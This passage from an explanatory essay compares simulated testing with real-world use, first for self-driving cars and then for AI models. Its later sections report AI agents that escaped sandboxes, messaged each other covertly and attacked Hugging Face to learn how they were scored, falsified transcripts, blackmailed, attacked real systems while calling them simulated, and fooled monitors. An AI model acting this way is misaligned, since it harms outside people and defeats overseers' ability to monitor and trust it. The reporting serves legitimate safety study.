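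This is the best case, in which nobody dies. With one death, the same level of confidence takes about 435 million miles, or 20 years. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, a developer would need to see about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same hundred cars.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes RAND and others for relying on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. That criticism is fair for estimates in the billions, but the 275 million figure doesn't use the bell curve. Driverless Future points out that RAND counted deaths when it should have counted fatal crashes, since one crash can kill several people. Correcting this makes human drivers look about 8% safer and raises the developer's requirement from 275 million miles to roughly 300 million.

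The calculation also assumes that the cars stay the same for 12.5 years. No developer would go that long without changing its software. After a large update, the developer has to argue that miles driven on the older version still count as evidence.

Simulation saves years only on rare events, because road tests can measure common accidents quickly. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. The same hundred cars could drive that far in about nine weeks.

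Simulation can save a great deal of road testing. Ten thousand simulated cars running at ordinary speed would cover 275 million miles in 46 days. Developers can save more time by skipping the uneventful miles. If a child runs into the road once in a million miles, a simulator can stage that event a thousand times in an afternoon, with small changes to the child's speed or the wetness of the road.

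Those 46 days give the developer 95% confidence about simulated streets. In *AI Sandboxes*, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) argue that a simulator can't support a claim about the real world without calibration and evidence that its results transfer. They also propose that a claim should be only as strong as the weakest evidence it needs. By that rule, a claim about real roads based on a billion simulated miles can be no stronger than the evidence that the simulator matches those roads.

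### Waymo's miles

Waymo began as Google's self-driving project in 2009. By 2015 its cars had driven 1.3 million miles autonomously, with trained drivers ready to take over, and by early 2020 they had passed 20 million on public roads. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix later that year.

Waymo reported its first million driverless miles in February 2023, and Waymo (2023) counted two collisions over those miles serious enough for a police report. By the end of June 2026, according to Waymo, the total was over 270 million, with about 50 million driven in the last three months. At that pace Waymo drives RAND's 275 million miles in about a year and a half, but only because its cars are already in service.

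Waymo used simulation alongside all this. Waymo (2026) reports billions of miles of simulated driving, at a time when its cars had driven just under 200 million miles on real roads without a driver. Its new simulator, the Waymo World Model, builds on Genie 3. Engineers can describe a scene in words, simulate a tornado or an elephant in the road, change the weather on a recorded drive, or rerun a drive to see whether the car could safely have gone ahead where it gave way.

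Waymo's simulated elephant came from DeepMind's Genie 3, not from data collected by Waymo's own cars. DeepMind had trained Genie 3 on an enormous, varied collection of videos, and Waymo then trained it further to produce the laser measurements that its cars rely on. Most driving simulators learn only from the developer's own road data. Both kinds of simulator learn from the real world first, so even this part of Waymo's work isn't strictly simulation-first. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that the company expects the new simulator to help it enter more cities, which would make simulation a way to speed up deployment.

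The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, examined reports from 2021 to 2024 covering about 50 million driverless miles. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers had in the same places, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's own comparison, which counts crashes in which anyone was hurt, covered 220.6 million miles by March 2026. The two comparisons give surprisingly different results for individual cities.

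| City | Crashes a person would report to police (IIHS) | Crashes with any injury (Waymo) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 72% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 62% fewer |
| Austin | 4% more | 79% fewer |

The Austin result in the insurers' study is based on few miles. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars have 0.70 injury crashes per million miles, close to their 0.57 in Phoenix, but Waymo estimates that human drivers have 7.25 in San Francisco and 2.03 in Phoenix. The 90% reduction in San Francisco therefore depends heavily on Waymo's high estimate for human drivers there. The company weights the human figures towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which is reasonable, and raises them to account for unreported injury crashes. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the overall reduction falls from 82% to about 73%, which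 is still large.

Deaths are harder to compare. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone. The Waymo was not at fault, but the death counts in the comparison because the human death rate also includes blameless drivers. With one death on the record, RAND's method requires 435 million miles, and Waymo had driven 270 million by the middle of 2026. The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Over the 220.6 million miles, human drivers would have had about 50 crashes with a serious injury or a death, and Waymo's cars had about three.

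Waymo has simulated billions of miles of driving without catching every problem. In Atlanta and Austin, its cars drove past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing, although school buses are ordinary vehicles that any driving simulator could include. The company issued a software fix in November 2025. A year later the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents reported to NHTSA happened after the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo reported no collisions.

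### Tesla's customers

Tesla took a more direct route. It sells cars with driver-assistance software, asks owners to watch the road, and learns from what happens on the road. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software, or FSD, had 1.74 million active subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026), a Chinese account of the company's results. Tesla also uses simulators, but no other company has had as many customers driving with its software.

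Tesla's customers have driven billions of miles with FSD on, but all that real-world data did not make Tesla the first to run cars without drivers. Its driverless taxis had covered only about 2 million miles by the end of September 2026, less than a hundredth of Waymo's total three months earlier. Miles driven with an owner supervising are weaker evidence than they seem, because the owner may take over just before the mistake that the engineers most need to see. The engineers can study the takeover, but they then have to work out what the car would have done next, usually by simulating it.

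Compton (2026) reported in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* that Tesla's head of AI said in July 2026 that its driverless cars had gone more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents". That distance is too short to be strong evidence that the cars are safe. At the serious-injury crash rate Waymo uses for human drivers in the cities where it operates, ordinary drivers would also drive that far without such a crash about nine times in ten.

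Tesla then put its Cybercab, a two-seat taxi, into service in Austin on 3 September. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counts eight crashes in about two months. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, four happened in driverless service at no more than about 5 miles an hour, and the two that caused injuries happened in faster tests with a driver on board. Nobody can calculate a crash rate without the Cybercab's mileage. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, found that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled because its fleet had grown so much, even though its crash rate per mile fell.

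NHTSA has also received a petition that accuses Tesla's taxis of speeding in school zones. So far, the agency has agreed only to evaluate the complaint. Its *ODI Resume* (2026) estimates that about 1,000 vehicles are involved and lists no crashes.

Tesla's customers carry much of the risk of its approach. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three further deadly crashes in which the company's software was reportedly on. That doesn't establish that the software caused them, and the public records are so heavily redacted that outsiders can't easily tell whether it did.

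Tesla did arrive first with a product that ordinary people could buy and use on most roads. It has charged for it for years, while Waymo had no public driverless service for its first eleven years.

### Uber and Cruise

In March 2018, a car Uber was testing on public roads in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the US, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software reclassified her several times, as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it restarted its prediction of her path. Uber hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing.

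Uber's engineers had also built in a one-second delay before emergency braking, so that the car wouldn't brake hard at every false alarm. They were relying on the driver to intervene, but she was looking at her phone. The investigators named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors.

People often cross the road away from junctions, and a simulator could have staged this thousands of times. But a team that overlooks jaywalkers when it writes the software may also overlook them when it writes the tests. A second operator in the car would have helped most. That was a cheap measure that had little to do with simulation, and Uber had dropped it a few months earlier. Uber suspended its road tests after the crash and sold the self-driving business to a smaller rival, Aurora, in a deal it announced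 in December 2020.

Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, got much further. By 2022 it was carrying passengers in San Francisco without a driver, and in 2023 it was expanding into other cities. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car then tried to pull over, as it should after a minor crash, and dragged her about 20 feet.

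California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later. The company recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision, and in 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December. Cruise had also simulated heavily, so its failure can't be attributed simply to too little simulation. The crash and the false report ended a service that had been second only to Waymo's, which shows that a company may lose the time it gains by expanding early.

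### How much of this is due to simulation?

Nobody has run Waymo without its simulators, so the size of their contribution is unknown. Several other differences could explain why it leads.

Waymo's cars carry lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, as well as radar and cameras. Tesla relies on cameras. Lidar can detect an obstacle in the dark that a camera might miss, whatever the developer did in simulation. Waymo also chose an easier problem. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on city streets the company has already mapped, while Tesla has tried to build software for almost any road. A narrower service is easier to simulate and to make safe.

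Waymo drove 20 million miles on public roads, with trained employees behind the wheel, before it opened its driverless service. Those miles exposed faults and supplied the data for its simulators. Waymo and Tesla may differ most in who supervised the unfinished system, since Waymo paid employees to watch the road while Tesla relies on customers who pay for a subscription.

Waymo is also easier to study because it volunteers its mileage. Companies must report their crashes to NHTSA but not their mileage, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. In the same records, Cruise had 50 crashes of the kind people report to the police and Waymo had 89, but without Cruise's mileage, no one can tell which company drove more safely. To calculate Waymo's rate, the researchers had to read every crash description and decide whether a person would have reported it, a method that *Rise of the machines*,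 the IIHS study, calls unsustainable as fleets grow.

Money also mattered, but having a rich owner wasn't enough. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded Waymo for more than a decade while Waymo earned very little revenue, and few developers have an owner that patient. General Motors put more than $10 billion into Cruise before giving up on it.

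## What does simulated testing show, and what appears only in real use?

Waymo can compare its simulated streets with real ones because it has recorded millions of miles of driving. Developers of language models have less real-world data for such a comparison. Their simulated customers are usually other programs, and the model being tested was trained on a lot of text about how people test AI. Simulated testing justifies a delay only if its results hold in real use.

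### A training method or a finished model

A simbox tests a training method, which the developers then run again from scratch on real knowledge. Andon Labs tests finished models, so the Claude that runs its simulated vending machine is the same one customers can use.

Retraining is the weak point in Cannell's plan because the method may not produce a kind agent the second time. Testing in more simulated villages wouldn't show whether it will, since the final run uses data that none of them contained. A theory of why the method works would help a lot, because developers could use the villages to test its predictions. Nobody has such a theory, and most progress in deep learning has come from trial and error.

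Supporters of sandbox testing reply that developers should vary the simulated worlds widely instead of copying ours too closely. With enough variation, the real world should fall somewhere within the range. They would also give the new agent the same early upbringing as the tested agents, as well as the same design, and introduce it to the real world gradually. These are sensible precautions against differences the developers can think of, such as wealth or the number of neighbours, but they help less with differences the developers can't foresee.

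A developer that tests a finished model releases exactly what it tested, so retraining can't introduce new problems. But conditions still change on release, because real customers write differently from simulated ones and a real job may last for months. What counts as good behaviour can also change, since an agent that has learned to care about the inhabitants of a simulation has not necessarily learned to care about us. A model that can tell simulation from real use may also behave differently in each.

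### The weakest piece of evidence

To apply their weakest-evidence rule, Singh and colleagues have a reviewer write down the claim, list every kind of evidence whose failure would sink it, and grade each kind as absent, weak, moderate or strong. The worst grade on the list is the limit for the claim:

grade of the claim ≤ min(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

Here e₁ to eₙ are the grades of the necessary items. One worked example concerns agents that use software tools. WebArena gives an agent working copies of web applications, and ToolSandbox gives it simulated tools that keep track of what it has done. Suppose an agent completes most of its tasks in both, and its developer claims it is safe to use with real accounts.

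| Evidence the claim needs | Grade |
|---|---|
| Complete records of what the agent did | Strong |
| Tests that other people can repeat | Strong |
| Tests with hostile instructions hidden in what the agent reads | Weak |
| Evidence that irreversible actions would turn out as they did in the sandbox | Weak |
| Evidence that permission limits would hold on real accounts | Absent |

The grade for the claim is "absent". Running ten thousand more tasks wouldn't change it, because they would only strengthen items that are already strong. If the developer tested the permission limits, the two weak items would then limit the grade. The developer could also make a narrower claim that the evidence does support, which is that the agent completes these tasks with these tools.

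A developer can also change the product, for example by adding a separate program that blocks any payment over $50. The claim then depends mostly on the blocker, which needs its own tests.

The rule limits how strong a conclusion a reviewer may draw, but it does not estimate the probability of harm. It is also only as reliable as the list of items. Singh and colleagues count unclear evidence as absent and forbid dropping an item because its grade is inconvenient, but neither precaution helps with an item that nobody thought to include.

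### Models that notice the test

Unlike a driving program, a language model might behave more cautiously because it suspects that it is being tested. Researchers call a model's ability to tell that it is being tested "evaluation awareness" and have been measuring it since about 2025.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models a mix of records from tests and real use and asked which were which. The score is the chance of rating a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gets 0.5 and perfect sorting gets 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Both did better on agents' tasks than on ordinary chats.

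Some models say without being asked that they might be in a test. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13% of its conversations with an automated auditor. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so less often. But when testers asked, both models could often tell a test from real use, so a model that doesn't mention being tested may still have noticed.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested seems to affect its behavior. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues put models in charge of a fictional company's email, where they learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded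 that it was being tested. The researchers didn't assign these beliefs, so the comparison can't prove that the belief caused the difference. Stronger evidence comes from Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5, which behaved somewhat worse when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in a test.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, now asks readers to treat its results with caution, partly because models are increasingly aware when they are being tested. In one set of tests, AISI gave models sabotage that was already under way. Claude Mythos Preview continued it 7% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. These figures alone don't show how much of that gap is due to a difference in awareness.

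More realistic simulations help. Researchers have built a simulated coding job inside an AI company, and no tested model could reliably tell its records from real ones. Some kinds of behaviour found in simulations also appear in real use. About a year after the blackmail experiment, a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a popular charting library, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. Anthropic (2026) treats this as a real-world warning of the behaviour it looks for in simulations. The blackmail experiment showed that models might coerce people, but its percentages don't measure how often they do so in real work.

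### Could a simulation fool a very capable AI?

Some people expect that even realistic simulations will eventually stop fooling AI systems. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that a superintelligent system could recognise reality with great confidence. The real world contains a plausible explanation of how the AI came to exist, including people who could have built it and far more computing power than it needs to run. The real world also reacts in ways that are hard to fake. If the AI makes a brilliant trade on the stock market, human traders respond with a billion trades over the next day. A simulator would have to invent a response that looked like the product of a whole market of human minds.

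Cannell's ignorant villagers are one answer, since someone who has never heard of a computer can't work out whether the village contains enough computing power to run a villager. This addresses much of the argument while the villagers remain ignorant, but it makes more depend on the retraining, which introduces modern knowledge.

Another proposal accepts that the AI will know about simulations and tries to keep it unsure whether it is in one. Developers train it in a small simulation, release it into a larger one, and repeat this several times. When it reaches the real world, it may suspect that it is in yet another simulation and behave well in case someone outside is judging it. The same companion page objects that an AI worried about distant simulators would have no reason to think they wanted it to be kind to humans. A more practical objection appeared in 2026, when models that doubted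 their surroundings were real used that doubt as a reason to be careless.

### Tests that reached real people

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws. The agents worked in separate sandboxes and weren't supposed to communicate with one another or reach the internet. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

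Many of these agents were given tasks that were impossible as set. They had found a way to produce the right answers without doing the work, but they believed the scoring program would check their method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check this, so the attack couldn't have raised their scores.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes several missed warnings. One OpenAI team had noticed agents exchanging messages in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how much those exchanges mattered, and the tests resumed. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, 93% were among the 198 (out of 898) that no model had ever solved, a pattern already present in OpenAI's results before the attack.

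METR also found that the agents had made small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A sealed environment is supposed to give researchers a complete record, but some of this record came from agents that were trying to mislead whoever scored it.

Anthropic's cases began with a mistake. An outside partner had built cybersecurity exercises in which Claude models had to break into a fictional target. The instructions said that there was no internet access, but the partner's environment was connected to the internet by a configuration error. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, each involving a different model:

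- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real and assumed that attacking it was allowed.
- An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real, decided that it was looking at a complete copy, and broke into an outside system. It stopped when it realised its mistake. When Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, the model usually carried on.
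- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it had been unable to abandon its task.

Anthropic's usual checks before release had not revealed that Claude might behave this badly. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. To check for cases it had missed, it searched about 481 million transcripts and found none as serious.

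AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm. It has since tightened its sandboxes and monitoring.

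### What went wrong at the boundary

Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together different failures. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic's models had internet access by accident, and AISI opened the connection on purpose. He thought the common fault was a lack of monitoring. That is mostly right, although AISI's security monitoring did raise the alarm, and staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. OpenAI's monitoring did not detect its agents' activity until 19 July, more than a week after they had turned to Hugging Face.

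Saad counts lower risk to the outside world among the ethical advantages of simulated testing, but these failures show that the advantage lasts only while the boundary around the test holds. All three organisations had also reduced or removed the usual safeguards to find out what the models could do, so when the boundary failed, the public was exposed to a less restrained system than any ordinary customer could have used.

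Monitoring can also fail if it relies on the model's own account. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a Claude model, over the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which repeatedly described everything as simulated, and about half when Anthropic removed that reasoning.

Anthropic at first accepted that reasoning, and suggested in July that its models attacked real systems because they thought the systems were part of the exercise. By September it no longer believed this fully explained the attacks. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence one piece at a time, were much more likely to judge that the system was real. Anthropic also edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the system was real, then let the model continue. Mythos 5 admitted more often that it might do harm, but kept attacking until the evidence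 was unmistakable.

Anthropic then rebuilt the situation as a simulation. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In about three-quarters of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as fake. In the rest, it treated the computers as real but the people as bots or actors. No model did severe harm while stating that everything was real.

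This reverses the pattern of the blackmail experiment, where Claude Opus 4 behaved better when it identified the scenario as a test. Testers therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that a model will always behave worse, or always better, in real use. Whether it behaves better or worse seems to depend on what kind of test it takes the scenario to be. A model has a reason to behave well in an apparent test of character, but it may behave worse in an apparent hacking game because it concludes that nobody can get hurt.

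In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. In AISI's own incident reconstructions, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results with other companies' models. These findings are a reason not to dismiss simulated tests on the grounds that the model is right to call them simulations and that breaking into an imaginary company harms no one.

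Anthropic trains its models largely in simulated environments, and suspects that this may bias them towards assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were fake. In one, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that this was "a sandbox anyway". The behaviour became rarer as training went on, so Anthropic doesn't think that training rewarded it, but has not found a single root cause. If the suspicion is right, developers who do more of a model's training in simulated offices will have to work harder to get it to recognise real ones.

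Simulation was still the best tool for finding out what had gone wrong. Nobody could ethically repeat the attacks on real companies, and a single incident doesn't show how often the behavior occurs. In its rebuilt scenarios, Anthropic could compare eight models and test explanations. It gave a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 more practice at respecting limits, for example on impossible tasks that rewarded only stopping. On a ten-point scale of how badly a model twists evidence to suit its task, this copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. But Anthropic thought of most of these tests only after learning from real incidents what to look for.

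*Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), an article on the technology news site XenoSpectrum, reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether newer models attacked less because they were better trained or because they were more aware of being tested. More simulations may not settle this disagreement.

### Learning by release

Direct developers can instead learn from real use. OpenAI calls its version iterative deployment. It releases a system, watches how people use and misuse it, and applies the lessons to a stronger one. In 2019 it released GPT-2, an early language model, in four sizes over nine months, releasing the largest last because it feared misuse.

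In a 2025 post on safety, OpenAI presented its caution over GPT-2 as part of an older view, in which AGI would arrive in one sudden jump. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting history, arguing that GPT-2's staged release was already iterative deployment. He also complained that the post tips OpenAI towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Releasing in steps gives a developer time to stop between them, but much of that time is wasted if the developer stops only when somebody else proves there is a danger.

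In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon found a fault that the company's tests had missed. The model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with almost anything they said. In one widely shared conversation, it praised a user for stopping their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the rollout.

OpenAI explained in May that its standard tests had looked good and that users in a small live trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it. The company had also begun using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, which it thought had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

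Release exposed the problem within days. But this is weaker evidence against simulated testing than it looks, because a simulated user with a terrible business idea is easy to write, and OpenAI hadn't made sycophancy part of its release tests. Real users also contributed to the problem because people often like flattery, so both the live trial and the ratings favoured it.

Anthropic made a similar choice with Mythos 5. It trained one version with some early exercises in respecting limits and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse in alignment tests, though the difference was no larger than the variation between earlier runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and is now reasonably confident that leaving the exercises out was a mistake. Both companies had weak evidence of a problem from their testers and strong evidence that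 people liked using the product.

### Aeroplanes and demons

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker defended learning from use on principle in a response to *AI 2040*, which proposes pausing AI development at a high level of capability and using AI to research alignment before going further. Decker doubts that researchers would find anything deep without contact with the systems they are worried about. He compares alignment to aviation safety, which has no grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. When metal fatigue in an engine causes a crash, regulators require inspections. Engineers also test in advance, build in redundancy and watch for anything unusual, and Decker expects AI to become safe in the same piecemeal way.

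The blogger Scott Alexander answered with a story in which Decker falls into Hell and slow-witted demons enslave him. They beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape, and he soon stops doing both. The demons then plan to make a million copies of him and give them superhuman strength. They aren't worried about a revolt, because beatings have solved every problem so far, and they will beat any copies that cause a new one. Alexander asks Decker whether this would work on him.

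Alexander thinks that AI belongs somewhere between aeroplanes and people. He cites the Hugging Face attack as evidence, since aeroplanes in a wind tunnel don't work together to falsify the results. He concedes that research suggests misbehaviour learned in one kind of training doesn't immediately spread to very different settings, and that AI companies may well fix the impossible tasks that set off this particular attack.

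His story shows why a good track record can mislead, though it gives little indication of how likely a revolt is. If a system behaves well because people can still correct it, years of good behaviour are poor evidence about what it will do when they can't. Decker's aeroplanes don't pose this problem, because an engine doesn't conceal its cracks while inspectors have authority over it.

Decker is right that researchers need something real to study, and his own example includes plenty of testing before anyone crashes. But ordinary release can't show, at least in time to help, how a system behaves once people can no longer correct it. Cannell's final test, in which one agent wins power over its whole world, is meant to show this while the agent is still confined to the simulation.

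### Failures that nobody can take back

OpenAI needed about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o, but other failures last longer. Anthropic can stop running Opus 4.7, but that doesn't undo the model's bulk download of a real company's user data. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, can't recall every copy. In the worst case that safety researchers worry about, a system takes all control away from people, who then can't act on what they learned from the failure.

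Learning from failures after release works best when mild failures come before serious ones of the same kind and someone acts on the mild ones. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and has since tightened its sandboxes, monitoring and alignment requirements. The messages its staff noticed in May were an even milder warning, but the attack still happened in July.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, disagrees with an assumption that both sides of this argument tend to make, that the danger begins at release. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. He expects a capable model with bad aims to do harm during training or internal tests. OpenAI's timeline supports him. The agents' first message dates from 12 May, during a training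 run, and OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the attack, so a delay in release would have made no difference.

This also makes it harder to treat simulation as a safe stage before real use. Some evaluators now want outside testers to start during training instead of in the last days before a release. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier testing, tighter sandboxes and better monitoring would all help. He doubts they would be enough, because it is hard to build a secure sandbox for something much smarter than its builders.

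## How much time do AI companies give to testing before release?

Most outside testers still see a new model only in the last days or weeks before its release, and they say they get less time than they used to. Public information about this comes mainly from journalists citing mostly anonymous sources, and it is most complete for OpenAI.

### From six months to a few days

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. It said it spent more than six months of that time making the model safer. That work included fixing problems, so six months is a high estimate of the test window, the time testers have with a system before its release.

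On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing from months to days. Eight people familiar with the matter said the work had less time and fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) on Investing.com. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that testers sometimes get less than a week. Some researchers inside the company said it no longer tested rigorously for dangers such as help with biological weapons. Someone who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only two months into the work, so a team with a week would probably have missed them.

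These are the testers' allegations. OpenAI accepted that testing had become shorter but told the newspaper that automated tests had made the process more efficient. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated rules on dangerous capabilities.

Those rules, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), came out four days after the story. In them, OpenAI says it can now release better models more often than ever, and so needs tests that suit a faster pace. Every model the rules cover goes through automated tests, and the results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. If the scores stay below set levels, the panel can recommend that OpenAI take no further action. If the panel wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", which may involve human experts, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. OpenAI promises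 to bring in the outside evaluators "when available and feasible". The rules list the testing steps but set no minimum number of days.

Automation partly justifies a shorter testing window, because a computer can put a thousand scripted questions to a model in an evening. But scripted tests find only the faults that someone thought to test for. OpenAI had written no test for flattery when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o later that month.

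METR tested OpenAI's o3 model the same April. It said it had done the tests in a relatively short time, using only simple agent software, and expected that more effort would bring out better performance. Hurried tests for dangerous abilities often have this weakness, because failing to get a model to do something doesn't show that the model can't do it. OpenAI accepts this in its framework, where it treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

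By July 2026, testers were complaining about more than one company. Some told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios doesn't name the companies, so the article doesn't show whether OpenAI in particular had given testers more or less time since 2025.

### What a tester can do in a week

The number of days is a poor measure of testing unless we also know how much testers can use the model in that time. According to Axios, researchers often share one connection to the model with other testers. The company also limits how fast they can send requests, so they use up their allowance before they have asked all their questions.

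Suppose a team wants to give a model 200 tasks, five times each, and each attempt takes three hours. It has five days, and the cap lets it run ten attempts at once. (These numbers are invented.) The team can complete

120 hours × 10 ÷ 3 hours = 400 attempts

out of the 1,000 it planned. If the model does something dangerous in one attempt in 500, the chance of seeing this at least once in n attempts is 1 − 0.998ⁿ. That comes to 55% with 400 attempts and 86% with 1,000.

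The company could fix this particular problem without delaying its release. If it raised the cap to 25 attempts at once, all 1,000 would fit into the same five days. But people would still need time to read the records, notice something odd and invent a test for it. That is presumably how GPT-4's testers found new dangers in their third month.

Better tests also cost more. A client asked Chris Canal, who runs the AI evaluation company EquiStamp, for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. He told Axios that to do this responsibly he would have to buy information about such flaws, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Each flaw would cost $50,000 to $100,000, so twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million. One leading AI company dismissed the problem and told him that its model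 could look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which is an alarming suggestion after the break-in at Hugging Face.

Companies grant access voluntarily, so testers are in a weak position to demand better terms. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, said that testers therefore have to "stay on their good side", and he attributed the short testing windows, limited access and expensive tests to this. Even without a threat, an organisation that depends on an invitation to test the next model has a reason to be careful about how it describes the current one.

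Greater access can come with limits on what evaluators may publish. METR saw a good deal of confidential material for its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, published in November 2026. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

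METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its own findings depended on the cut material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than silent editing, but readers still have to take the conclusions largely on trust because Anthropic has competitors. Competition can therefore weaken public evidence even when testers had enough time.

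Evaluators have tried to agree on minimum terms. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions AEF-1, a standard METR staff contributed to, which covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. Testers can cite such a standard when a company offers them three days, but the company can still reject the terms and decline the test.

### How quickly a finding ages

A longer window has a cost as well, because it leaves more time for the evidence to become outdated.

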